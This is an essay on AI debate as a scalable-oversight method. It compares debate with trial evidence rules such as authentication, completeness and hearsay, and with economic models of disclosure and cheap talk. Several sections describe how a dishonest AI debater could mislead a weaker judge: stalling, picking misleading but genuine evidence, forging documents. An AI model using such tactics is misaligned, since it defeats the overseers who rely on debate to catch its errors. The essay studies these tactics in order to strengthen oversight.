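# Exhibits, disclosure and checkable evidence in trials and in AI debate

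## What a judge can check without trusting either side

AI debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less informed or less capable judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, meaning any method that lets people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot assess unaided. Debate resembles a trial, where advocates who know the case argue before a jury that does not. But trial advocates also show the jury documents, objects and recordings, under rules about where these came from and what each side must hand over. Designs for AI debate differ widely in whether the judge gets similar evidence.

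### The basic protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original version of AI debate as a short game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, with copies of a model competing over many rounds and the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

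The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, an agent that lies gives its opponent a way to win. Training should then settle with both agents telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by lying. Irving and colleagues support this hope with an argument from complexity theory about how hard a question a limited judge could decide, but they think only experiments can show whether the claim is true.

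"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. A judge who has never ordered a passport cannot confirm from this exchange that the service takes two weeks. The judge's only reason to believe Bob is that Alice, who wants to win, did not contradict him.

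A judge cannot learn from an opponent's silence when the two sides keep contradicting each other. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin. When the subject matter is too large to show the judge, such as an enormous photograph of the sky, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small pieces of it, provided the pieces cannot be faked.

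"AI Safety via Debate" tested this kind of checking with an image classifier that judged handwritten digits from six revealed pixels. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had named in advance, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them, so the judge could rely on each pixel without trusting either agent. The classifier identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the true digit won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. The two figures are not fully comparable. The classifier chose among ten digits on its own and between only two in the debate, which made the debate easier to judge, but the liar was counted as the winner if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded, which made it harder for the honest agent to win.

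A companion announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a version for people, in which two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. The debaters may lie, but each may also reveal one genuine pixel of the photograph to the judge. If Alice falsely claims that a certain spot is green, Bob can expose the lie by revealing that pixel, and if he declines to, he effectively concedes the point. The OpenAI team played this only informally and reported that the honest side tended to win.

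### Consultancy and information asymmetry

Testing whether an opponent helps the judge requires a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual one, consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge can question the consultant, who gets twice a debater's text allowance so that the judge reads about as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of the common practice of training models on human ratings, in which raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true.

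Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a likely weak baseline, because half of the consultants are told to defend a wrong answer. To see how far a protocol would amplify mistakes that a model already makes, they also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer. Judges were as easily convinced when the consultant picked a wrong answer as when it picked a right one, but they rejected the wrong picks far more often when an opponent was present. Something like consultancy already happens in daily life, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

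Experimenters also need debaters who are more capable than the judge, and in 2018 few models could outperform a human. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge instead of relying on them to reason better. In this set-up, called information asymmetry, the debaters can see material, such as a story, that the judge cannot. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story of roughly 28,000 characters. The judge saw only their arguments and some short excerpts, which the software highlighted as verbatim. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

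Hiding a text from the judge creates the gap between debater and judge, but it also guarantees that there is a text against which someone can check a quotation. Kenton and colleagues object that the gap between people and very capable AI will extend to mathematical and logical reasoning and to creativity. Checking a hidden text does not settle a dispute about whether a line of reasoning is sound.

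### One contract, argued twice

A Canadian dispute shows the difference a checkable item makes. In May 2002, the cable company Rogers made an agreement with the telephone company Aliant to rent space on utility poles for $9.60 per pole per year. In January 2005, Aliant gave one year's notice that it was ending the agreement.

Suppose first that the judge hears only the two companies' accounts. Rogers says the agreement runs for five years and neither side can leave before then. It adds that building its own line of poles would take well over a year, so nobody in its position would have agreed to less. Aliant says either side can leave at any time on a year's notice, which it calls generous. Both accounts are plausible, but both are testimony, meaning statements whose value depends on the reliability of the person or model making them. If Aliant had invented the right to leave early, Rogers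 could deny it, but the judge would have only one company's word against the other's.

Section 8.1 of the contract sets a term of five years, renewed for five years at a time, "unless and until terminated by one year prior notice in writing" from one of the companies. The contract is an exhibit, meaning an object, document or recording put before the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge who decides the facts), as distinct from someone's statement about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates the same distinction with a knife. If the knife is in court, the fact-finder can see its shape without relying on a witness.

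The judge can read the page and confirm that the contract has a five-year term and a right to end the agreement on a year's notice, that a comma stands before "unless", and that no words fix the date by which notice must arrive. Each of these is an anchor, a fact in the record that the judge can confirm without trusting either side. Neither company can now invent a clause, and the dispute narrows from what the contract contains to what one sentence of it means. Exhibits differ from anchors, however, since a forged contract is also an exhibit but gives the judge no anchor for what the parties agreed.

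### Authentic, complete, and does the conclusion follow?

A judge can ask three questions about any item a party offers as proof. The first is authenticity, or whether the item is what the party says it is. The second is completeness, or whether anything that would change the item's meaning or weight has been left out. The third is inference, or whether the item, if genuine, supports the conclusion the party draws from it.

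Both companies in the pole dispute relied on the same wording, so its authenticity was not in question, but they disagreed about what it meant. Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2006), found section 8.1 "clear and unambiguous" and sided with Aliant. It reasoned that, under the rules of punctuation, the comma made the notice provision apply to the whole sentence, so either company could leave at any time. Rogers had objected that this would make the promise of five years meaningless. The CRTC thus reached a confident conclusion with a genuine document and opposing arguments from two well-resourced parties before it.

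Thirteen months later the CRTC (2007) reversed itself on the point. The agreement followed a standard form that the regulator had approved in both English and French, and Rogers had now produced the French text, which allows termination only on notice given a year before the contract expires. The regulator held that it had made an error of law on "an incomplete record". It had overlooked a document that it had approved. Rogers stood to gain from the French version but had not filed it the first time, which shows that an opponent with every reason to search for missing evidence will not necessarily find it.

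Whether the evidence is complete also depends on what the decision-maker is trying to establish. Aliant objected that the French version should not be used to infer the parties' intentions, since they had not used French. The CRTC replied that the relevant intention was its own, because it had imposed the form, and that it regarded both versions as equally authoritative. In a privately negotiated contract, the French text might have counted for much less. The better reading of the clause still did not give Rogers everything it wanted. The price dispute concerned poles belonging to NB Power, an electricity company, and the CRTC concluded that it had no jurisdiction to enforce obligations over those poles.

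Genuine and complete evidence can also fail to help resolve a dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an accused man who drove to a certain town on a certain day. The prosecution says he went to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. Both accounts include the drive, so proving it does not help a jury choose between them. The same problems arise in an AI debate about a story hidden from the judge. Software can confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in the text, but the next paragraph may reverse its meaning, or the sentence may have little to do with the question.

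### Comparisons with litigation

Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy, because experts in court explain technical matters to people who lack the background. They also noted that, unlike in legal argument, the agents in their game choose what to argue for, so no one is forced to lie. Many later experiments instead assigned one debater the wrong side, which lets researchers test whether the debater with the correct answer wins.

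In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the New York University and Anthropic work, Bowman (2023) likened debate between models to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. In Bowman's account, debaters must back their factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run, and this requirement keeps them from making things up.

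Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, has drawn the most direct parallel between AI debate and evidence law. Courts admit relevant evidence by default, but they exclude some of it because long experience suggests that it misleads fact-finders. O'Keefe proposes applying that experience to AI debate by either training the debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or having a mediator screen out such arguments before the judge sees them. Either measure might well make a judge harder to fool, but neither gives the judge anything to check the debaters' claims against. For example, if the screened debate consists of two unsupported accounts of a contract, the judge still can't compare them with the contract itself.

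Michael and colleagues compared debate with adversarial litigation. A zealous advocate on each side is supposed to bring out the best evidence for that side, and missing evidence caused many of the errors they saw in consultancy. They also list critics' objections that results can depend on the lawyers' skill, that American prosecutors have more money than defenders and better access to forensic laboratories and crime scenes, and that advocates can keep evidence secret to ambush an opponent at trial. Some legal systems rely instead on a neutral magistrate who runs the investigation. Michael and colleagues don't think this would work for AI, because it requires a model with a reliable incentive to seek the truth, and building one is the problem debate is meant to solve.

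They do see one advantage over the courtroom, since the same model can argue both sides. This removes differences in skill and may remove differences in access to information. They are right about skill, but access is equal only if both copies have the same files, as both debaters did in their experiments. Identical advocates may also overlook the same things. When an audience member asked about two debaters who are both confidently wrong, Bowman answered that the judge has to verify the sources and the logic, and cannot rely on the opponent to raise every objection.

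### How much depends on having something to check

The next question is which debate designs give the judge something to check, and how much of debate's benefit depends on it. The clearest early hint comes from Kenton and colleagues, who ran debates on nine tasks. Judges did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked and a tool verified their quotations. On tasks with no hidden article, the advantage was small or absent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, because judges without the article were mostly guessing when they answered alone. Judges who could read the article did at least as well as those who heard the debate.

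In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judges, all weaker models, saw a full programming or logic problem and a proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. Adding a critic improved the verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Five pairings are few, but the transcripts suggest a reason for the split. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge treated its objections as testimony. Those judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, even though they could see the whole problem.

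## Why unverifiable claims can cancel out, and what verification adds

A judge who treats an objection as testimony must decide how much weight to give it when it comes from someone whose role is to object. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in trials, lobbying and advertising, and their answer depends on what the speakers can prove.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that do not directly affect anyone's payoff and cannot be checked. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls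 in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

Suppose a surveyor knows how much damage a storm did to a house, and any figure from nothing to $100,000 is equally likely. The insurer wants to pay the true amount. The surveyor wants to please the homeowner but fears an audit, and so wants the insurer to pay exactly $10,000 more than the true amount. If the insurer believed exact figures, the surveyor would add $10,000 to every one, so the insurer can't believe them. The most the surveyor can credibly convey is whether the damage is above or below $30,000. The insurer then pays the average for that range, which is $65,000 if the damage is above $30,000 and $15,000 if it is below. When the damage is exactly $30,000, the surveyor would like a payment of $40,000, which is halfway between the two, and so has no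 reason to prefer either message. If the surveyor wanted an extra $25,000 instead, no message could credibly convey anything about the damage.

The surveyor keeps some credibility because the surveyor and the insurer partly want the same thing, but two debaters in a zero-sum game have no common interest. Suppose that neither debater can prove anything, that lying carries no penalty, and that the judge has no independent knowledge of the question. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn a transcript into a verdict, the debaters can make the same statements for the same rewards whether answer A or answer B is true. They are therefore playing the same zero-sum game in both cases. Such a game has a single value under optimal play, so the debater for A wins equally often whether A is true or false.

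If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the judge will be right half the time. If A had a 70% chance of being true, the judge can do no better than ignore the debate and always choose A. Opposed claims leave the judge at the prior, the probability the judge assigned before anyone spoke. This holds only if the debaters play optimally, the judge can't check anything, and lying carries no penalty.

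### Evidence a party can hide but not forge

Hard evidence is evidence that a party can show or withhold but cannot fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this way of modelling communication to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. When there is only one party, the judge has to rely on suspicion. For example, a buyer can treat a seller's silence about a test report as bad news, and every seller except the one with the worst report then does better by showing it. This works only if the buyer knows that the report exists and which results the seller would want to hide.

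Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), showed that competition between parties can do the work of suspicion. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica give the condition: whatever the truth is, some party must want it known. Suppose the judge is about to reach a wrong conclusion. In a two-sided dispute, that conclusion costs one of the parties something. If that party can prove the truth, it will, and the judge will not make the mistake. The same reasoning applies to every possible mistake, so even a judge who doesn't understand the parties' strategies ends up fully informed. The argument needs all of the following:

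- The parties know the truth, and any party that would gain from revealing it holds the evidence to prove it.
- No party can forge or alter evidence.
- Whenever the judge is about to err, at least one party would do better if the truth came out.
- Producing the evidence costs less than the party stands to gain from it.
- The judge understands what the evidence proves.

The dispute between Rogers and Aliant met most of these conditions, but Rogers filed the helpful French text only after it lost. Courts compel disclosure partly because the party that would gain from a document often does not have it.

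Even a small cost of producing evidence can weaken the argument. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves roughly that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects further information to move the other's belief towards their own. A party that expects its opponent to reveal a lot therefore expects to gain less from its own efforts to influence the judge. It hides less evidence if hiding costs money, but discloses less if disclosing costs money, in which case the judge can be worse off with an extra party than without one.

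### Proving only part of the truth

Milgrom and Roberts's argument seems to require a party that can prove the whole truth, which few litigants can do. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) found that full revelation is possible with much less proof. Their *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995) looks for rules of inference that lead the judge to the full truth even when the judge knows little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers want different outcomes, "surprisingly little provability is needed", because some speaker always has an incentive to correct a mistaken inference.

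Suppose a buyer and a seller dispute which day a delivery arrived, and no document records the date. The buyer gains from a late date and the seller from an early one. The warehouse has a gate log for every day except the day of the delivery, and each log shows that no truck came. The judge can provisionally accept any proposed date and drop it if either side produces a log against it. Every false date hurts either the buyer or the seller, and whoever it hurts will produce the log for that day. Only the true date survives, even though nobody has proved it directly.

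Irving and colleagues effectively make an assumption of this kind when they hope that, in AI debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The honest debater must be able to disprove whatever its opponent says instead, using something the judge can check, even if it can't prove its own answer to the judge.

### Debate as a choice of facts to reveal

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of AI debate based on the idea of hard evidence. In the model, the world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of a function of those features, such as whether all the conditions in a list hold. Both debaters see every feature. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts with an accurate prior, updates it correctly on the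 revealed features, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the resulting estimate.

Kovařík and Carey do not let the debaters lie about features, which they justify by supposing that the judge can test any one feature per debate. If a debater misstated a feature, its opponent would point out the lie, and the judge could test that feature and penalise the liar. The possibility of a single test is therefore enough to deter debaters from lying about any feature, provided that the opponent notices the lie, the test is reliable and the penalty is large enough.

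However, truthful statements do not guarantee a truthful outcome. If the answer depends on no more than N features, the correct answer wins because either debater can reveal all of them, but with even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that debate handles badly.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, each with a 50% chance of holding, and all ten do. If the honest debater only has time to show eight, the judge still gives the claim a one-in-four chance. The dishonest debater only has to talk about something else. If one condition had failed, an honest debater arguing against the claim could have won by showing that one fact.

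Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an even or odd number of conditions hold, a judge who has seen all but one still can't tell the answer. If the judge also expects most conditions to fail, each one that turns out to hold makes the judge switch confidently from one answer to the other.

A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with the opponent's case that has an equally unlikely solution, which the opponent must then spend a turn revealing. The exchange about the passport and the expedited service in Irving and colleagues' holiday example has this form. Kovařík and Carey show that a dishonest debater can use one turn to raise a more elaborate problem that takes the honest debater several turns to answer, and can stall this way until the judge runs out of patience.

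Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like survey answers from unconnected people. The weight of a piece of evidence is the logarithm of how many times likelier it is if the answer is yes than if it is no, and these weights add up. Each debater reveals its N strongest pieces. The judge's final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the total weight shown for yes, minus the total shown for no. The remaining error comes from evidence the two sides had no time to show. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the yes side has twenty pieces of weight 1, and the no side has three of weight 4. All the evidence together favours yes by 8. In a debate of three turns each, the judge sees a total weight of 3 for yes and 12 for no, and so favours no by 9.

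Kovařík and Carey suggest that designers could test real debates by checking how much the outcome depends on who speaks last. If it depends heavily on this, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Passing the test proves little, however, because in the example just given the order of speaking makes no difference and the verdict is still wrong. The judge in the model also updates as if the revealed features had been picked at random, ignoring the debaters' reasons for choosing them.

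### One document on each side

Kovařík and Carey's debaters always have something true to reveal, but in many disputes a party looks for a document and finds none. To see how much a judge can learn from the documents each side finds, suppose one side is honest and the other dishonest, and the judge has no idea which. The honest side can find a genuine supporting document with probability 0.8, and the dishonest side can independently find a genuine but misleading one with probability 0.3.

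| Who produces a document | Probability | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the honest side | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Right |
| Only the dishonest side | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Wrong |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | A guess |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | A guess |

Only one side produces a document in 62% of cases, and that side is honest in about 90% of them (0.56/0.62). In the other 38% of cases, the judge can only guess and is right half the time. Overall, the judge is right 0.56 + 0.19 = 75% of the time.

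The missing document contributes more to the 90% than the one produced. The produced document multiplies the odds that the side that produced it is honest by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The other side's failure to produce one multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, because an honest side would seldom fail to find a document. A judge who doesn't know how likely each side was to find one cannot draw this inference.

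If both sides can forge documents without being detected, both will always produce one, and accuracy falls to 50%. If each side forges whenever its search fails and the judge catches half of the forgeries, accuracy recovers only partly, to 62.5%. Accuracy would also be 50% without any forgery if misleading documents were as easy to find as sound ones. The judge benefits from the gap between the 0.8 chance of finding a sound document and the 0.3 chance of finding a misleading one, and authentication only keeps forgery from narrowing that gap.

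The opponent adds nothing to the judge's accuracy here. In a consultancy with the same chances of finding a document, a judge who accepts the answer when the consultant produces a document, and rejects it otherwise, is also right 75% of the time. An opponent becomes useful when it can do more than produce its own document. If the honest side can show half the time that the other side's document is misleading, and the judge rules against the other side whenever this happens, accuracy rises to 84%. To show this, the honest side would need something the judge can check, such as the next page of the same document.

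### Costly lies and disputed meanings

Sometimes a party can distort the evidence but must spend money to do it, so lying is neither free nor impossible. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, model a dispute over damages in which both parties know the true figure, but the plaintiff wants a high one and the defendant a low one. Misstating the figure costs half the square of the distortion, since larger distortions take more fabrication and experts charge more for them. If the arbiter hears only the plaintiff, the plaintiff overstates the figure by 1 unit in the least wasteful equilibrium, and the arbiter, expecting this, subtracts 1. If the arbiter hears both parties and averages their figures, each distorts by only half a unit, and total spending on distortion falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

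In Emons and Fluet's model, every party lies, but the arbiter still finds the truth because it knows what lying costs and can work out how much each party will distort the truth. A judge of AI debaters has no comparable information, and a false sentence may be no harder for a language model to write than a true one.

Judges may also misread the evidence they get. *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification* analyses experts who present good evidence when it favours them and fabricate evidence when it doesn't. The judge sometimes mistakes good evidence for fabricated evidence, or the reverse. The experts always contradict each other. Any available good evidence still reaches the judge, because it favours one of the experts, but the judge may not recognise it as good.

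Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, go further and assume that the court has all the evidence. The parties disagree only about what it means, as Rogers and Aliant did about the comma in their contract. Each offers an interpretation, and the court picks the one that seems more likely given the evidence. If the court could rank interpretations perfectly, both parties would offer the most likely one, because either would lose by offering a less likely interpretation than its opponent's.

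If a court makes some errors in ranking the parties' interpretations, both sides have room to exaggerate. When one interpretation is four times as likely as the other, Froeb and colleagues' formula gives it an 80% chance of winning at a moderate level of error. As the error grows, that chance drops towards 50%. Each party then trades some chance of winning for a larger award if it wins. This biases decisions towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates.

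### Paid experts and maths problems

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested some of these predictions on 324 adults taking undergraduate classes at a large public university. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a maths problem from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. Everyone else first heard from two "experts", fellow participants whom the experimenters had picked at random and shown the correct answer.

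One expert earned 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. There were usually 11 listeners, so each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew that the experts were adversaries but not which one was on their side. In the basic condition each expert could state only "a" or "b", truthfully or not, so their statements were pure cheap talk.

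Some conditions added a penalty of $15, $5 or $1 to this competition for every false statement an expert made. In others, the experimenters verified the statements, either always or with a 50% chance decided by a die roll, and sometimes fined an expert $1 or $2 for a lie they caught. In a third group, the experts each had three chances to give reasons and answer each other's, either for free or for $1 each time, and the listeners read the transcript.

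The following estimates from Boudreau and McCubbins are percentage-point differences. The experts' truthfulness is compared with their truthfulness under competition alone, and the listeners' accuracy with that of the control group.

| Condition | Experts' truthfulness | Listeners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | n/a | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
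| Always verified | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Always verified, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Verified half the time | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Verified half the time, $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

Competition alone tended not to improve decisions, except when both experts told the truth, which raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 percentage points. Listeners seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must both be right. This was almost always true, because both experts lied on only two occasions. An opposed expert who understood the listeners' assumption would never have agreed with the honest one, so the listeners benefited from adversaries who passed up a chance to mislead them. AI debaters assigned to opposing answers cannot agree, and training them to win would discourage agreement even if it were possible.

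The penalties worked even when they were small. A $1 fine made the experts about as truthful as a $15 one, although a successful lie could earn them up to $5.50. But the experimenters knew all the answers and fined every false statement, whereas perjury can be punished only if someone discovers it.

The figures for verification need more care because Boudreau and McCubbins silently replaced any false statement they caught with the true one before the listeners heard it. No court does this, and cross-examination, which they give as the real-world counterpart, at most shows the jury that a witness's statement is doubtful. In the always-verified condition, listeners heard the correct answer twice and knew it was correct. Their accuracy rose because the experimenters had corrected the lies, and the experts did not become significantly more truthful unless a fine was added. The result mainly shows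 that people will use information they know to be reliable. Even then, some listeners answered wrongly, which Boudreau and McCubbins put down to boredom, slips and curiosity about what would happen.

### Could the listeners check the reasons?

The condition in which experts exchanged reasons is the most like an AI debate. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so listeners always faced a contradiction. Reasons are still cheap talk, and Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted no improvement, but accuracy rose by 44 points. They had allowed for one exception, a reason so clear that listeners could verify the answer themselves. Maths problems offer many such reasons. Someone who cannot solve an equation may still be able to substitute a proposed value and check whether it works.

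If this is why the reasons helped, they should have helped most on problems that listeners could follow. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, returned to the experiments and separated easy problems, which most of the control group answered correctly, from hard ones, which most did not. They also divided participants by SAT maths score. The table gives estimated earnings per problem for some conditions.

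| Condition | Easy problems | Hard problems | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | $0.29 | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.16 |
| Competition alone | $0.25 | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.19 |
| Free exchange of reasons | $0.45 | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.34 |
| Always verified | $0.45 | $0.38 | $0.26 | $0.32 |
| Verified half the time | $0.50 | −$0.09 | $0.32 | $0.29 |
| $15 penalty for lying | $0.53 | $0.40 | $0.35 | $0.36 |

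These are model estimates, and a few exceed the 50 cents that anyone could earn, but the pattern for reasons is clear. On easy problems, letting the experts argue added 20 cents to what listeners earned with competition alone. On hard problems it added nothing, while full verification and the $15 penalty still helped a lot. This is consistent with listeners checking the reasons themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that on hard problems the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts resorted to accusing each other of lying. But they did not observe anyone checking, and the reasons offered on hard problems may have been worse.

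Intermittent verification worked badly on hard problems. Listeners knew that the experimenters corrected false statements half the time, but they didn't know on which problems. They lost an estimated 9 cents per problem, while people working alone gained 2 cents. Listeners may have given false statements too much credit because some statements had been checked. When the experimenters imposed a $1 fine for lies they caught, earnings on hard problems rose to 43 cents.

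The results by skill fit the self-checking explanation less neatly. With competition alone, less skilled listeners earned 12 cents less per problem than more skilled ones, a significant difference. When the experts exchanged reasons, the less skilled gained more, and the gap shrank to 7 cents and was no longer significant. If listeners had to check the reasons, we might expect the better mathematicians to benefit most. Perhaps a good reason lets weaker listeners check an answer they could not have found themselves, while stronger listeners would often have solved the problem anyway. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable remaining gap. And the "less skilled" listeners had SAT maths scores as high as the 87th percentile, so many of them could follow a school-level argument once it was laid out.

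## How courts turn objects and documents into exhibits

Boudreau and McCubbins could correct false statements because they knew the answer to every maths problem. A trial judge does not know who is telling the truth and mostly controls what the jury sees and hears. In American federal courts, the judge does this by applying the Federal Rules of Evidence. The fact-finder, usually a jury, then decides what happened.

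Suppose prosecutors charge Hall, the finance director of a furniture company, with defrauding a bank. They say Hall counted March orders as February sales so the company would qualify for a loan. Their main exhibit is a printed email from Hall's account to Ortiz, the sales manager: "Move the March orders into February. The bank only looks at the February total."

### Is it really Hall's email?

The prosecutor must first show that the email is relevant. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless some other law excludes it. The email easily meets the relevance standard, because a person who wrote it is more likely to have meant to mislead the bank than a person who didn't.

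Rule 403 allows the trial judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. When the danger and the value are about equal, the jury sees the evidence. If the email ended with a crude joke about the loan officer, the judge could have the joke blacked out because it might turn jurors against Hall without helping to prove anything about the accounts.

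The prosecutor must next authenticate the email. Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that the email is what the prosecutor says it is. Ortiz could testify to receiving it, or the prosecutor could show that it answers a question Ortiz had just sent to Hall. Neither fact would prove that Hall wrote it, since somebody else could have used the account.

Rule 902 lets parties authenticate some items without calling a witness, including newspapers, sealed public records and, with a written certificate from a qualified person, data copied from a computer. The person certifying a copy usually compares hash values. A hash value is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Matching values can show that an email presented in court is identical to the one on a company's server, but not who wrote it.

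Whether a type of record is on the Rule 902 list can affect the outcome of a prosecution. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes recent federal prosecutions that failed to prove a person's Indian status, partly because tribal records are not on the list. The committee, a panel of judges and lawyers chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to the rules. It voted 8–1 to seek public comment on adding tribal records. The federal defenders, whose representative cast the dissenting vote, objected that record-keeping may vary between tribes and that tribes generally don't open their records to outsiders. A defendant might then face a tribal record that needs no witness to authenticate it and that the defence can't easily check.

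The original-document rule, Rule 1002, requires a party that wants to prove what a document says to produce the original. Any accurate printout of an email counts as an original, so the prosecutor can easily meet the rule. But Ortiz could not recite the email from memory while a copy was on the server. This restriction matters because a small slip, such as turning "Can we move the March orders?" into "Move the March orders", could change how the jury understands the email.

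Rule 602 limits witnesses to testifying about what they personally know. Ortiz can describe receiving the email and moving the orders, but not Hall's meeting with the bank unless Ortiz was there.

### The lines the prosecutor left out

Suppose the prosecutor's printout stops after two sentences, and the full email continues: "Ask the auditors first. If they object, leave the orders where they are." Rule 106 lets Hall's lawyer require the prosecutor to introduce those lines at the same time, because in fairness the jury should consider the whole email together. The rule also covers separate statements, such as Ortiz's reply. Since December 2023, prosecutors have been unable to exclude the missing part as hearsay.

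But Hall's lawyer has to know that the missing lines exist. Rule 106 doesn't give anyone the right to search the company's server; pre-trial disclosure covers that. The rule also can't supply evidence that nobody collected. If the investigators never asked the auditors what they had said, the jury may read the whole email and still not know whether Hall followed its advice.

### What does the email prove?

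Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove the truth of what the statement asserts. Rule 802 generally excludes hearsay, largely because the other side had no chance to question the speaker in front of the jury. Hall's email is admissible because Rule 801 exempts a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them.

Ortiz might also have written to a friend, "Hall has fooled the bank." Even if the prosecutor proved beyond doubt that Ortiz sent this message, the judge would normally exclude it as proof of the fraud. The jury could confirm that Ortiz wrote the sentence but not that it is true. A genuine document can therefore contain only testimony, and so can a quotation that software has matched to its source text in an AI debate.

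The hearsay rule has many exceptions, such as one for routine business records. Minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describe an amendment that would admit the earlier inconsistent statements of every witness who testifies. If it receives final approval, it is due to take effect on December 1, 2026. Suppose Ortiz told an investigator that Hall had ordered the change, then said at trial that it was a clerical error. Under the amendment, jurors could accept the earlier account as true, rather than using it only to doubt Ortiz.

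The jury may also need an accountant to explain when an order counts as a sale. Rule 702 admits expert testimony only if the prosecutor shows that it will more likely than not help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* (Kim, 2016) describes how this standard developed. Before the 1980s, courts admitted almost any qualified expert and left the jury to judge the testimony. Lawsuits over toxic substances then brought in experts with dubious theories about what had caused an illness, and the Supreme Court tightened the standard in *Daubert* (1993).

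An expert can mislead a jury by staying silent. In Kim's mathematical model of a civil trial, an expert may find a piece of evidence and hide it but cannot fabricate it. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of finding a decisive ledger, which is equally likely to favour either side. If the plaintiff must produce favourable evidence to win, their expert can do so 30% of the time, whether neutral or biased. Hiding an unfavourable ledger doesn't help the plaintiff, who loses without a favourable one anyway. The defendant wins if nobody proves anything, and so has more to gain from an expert who hides evidence.

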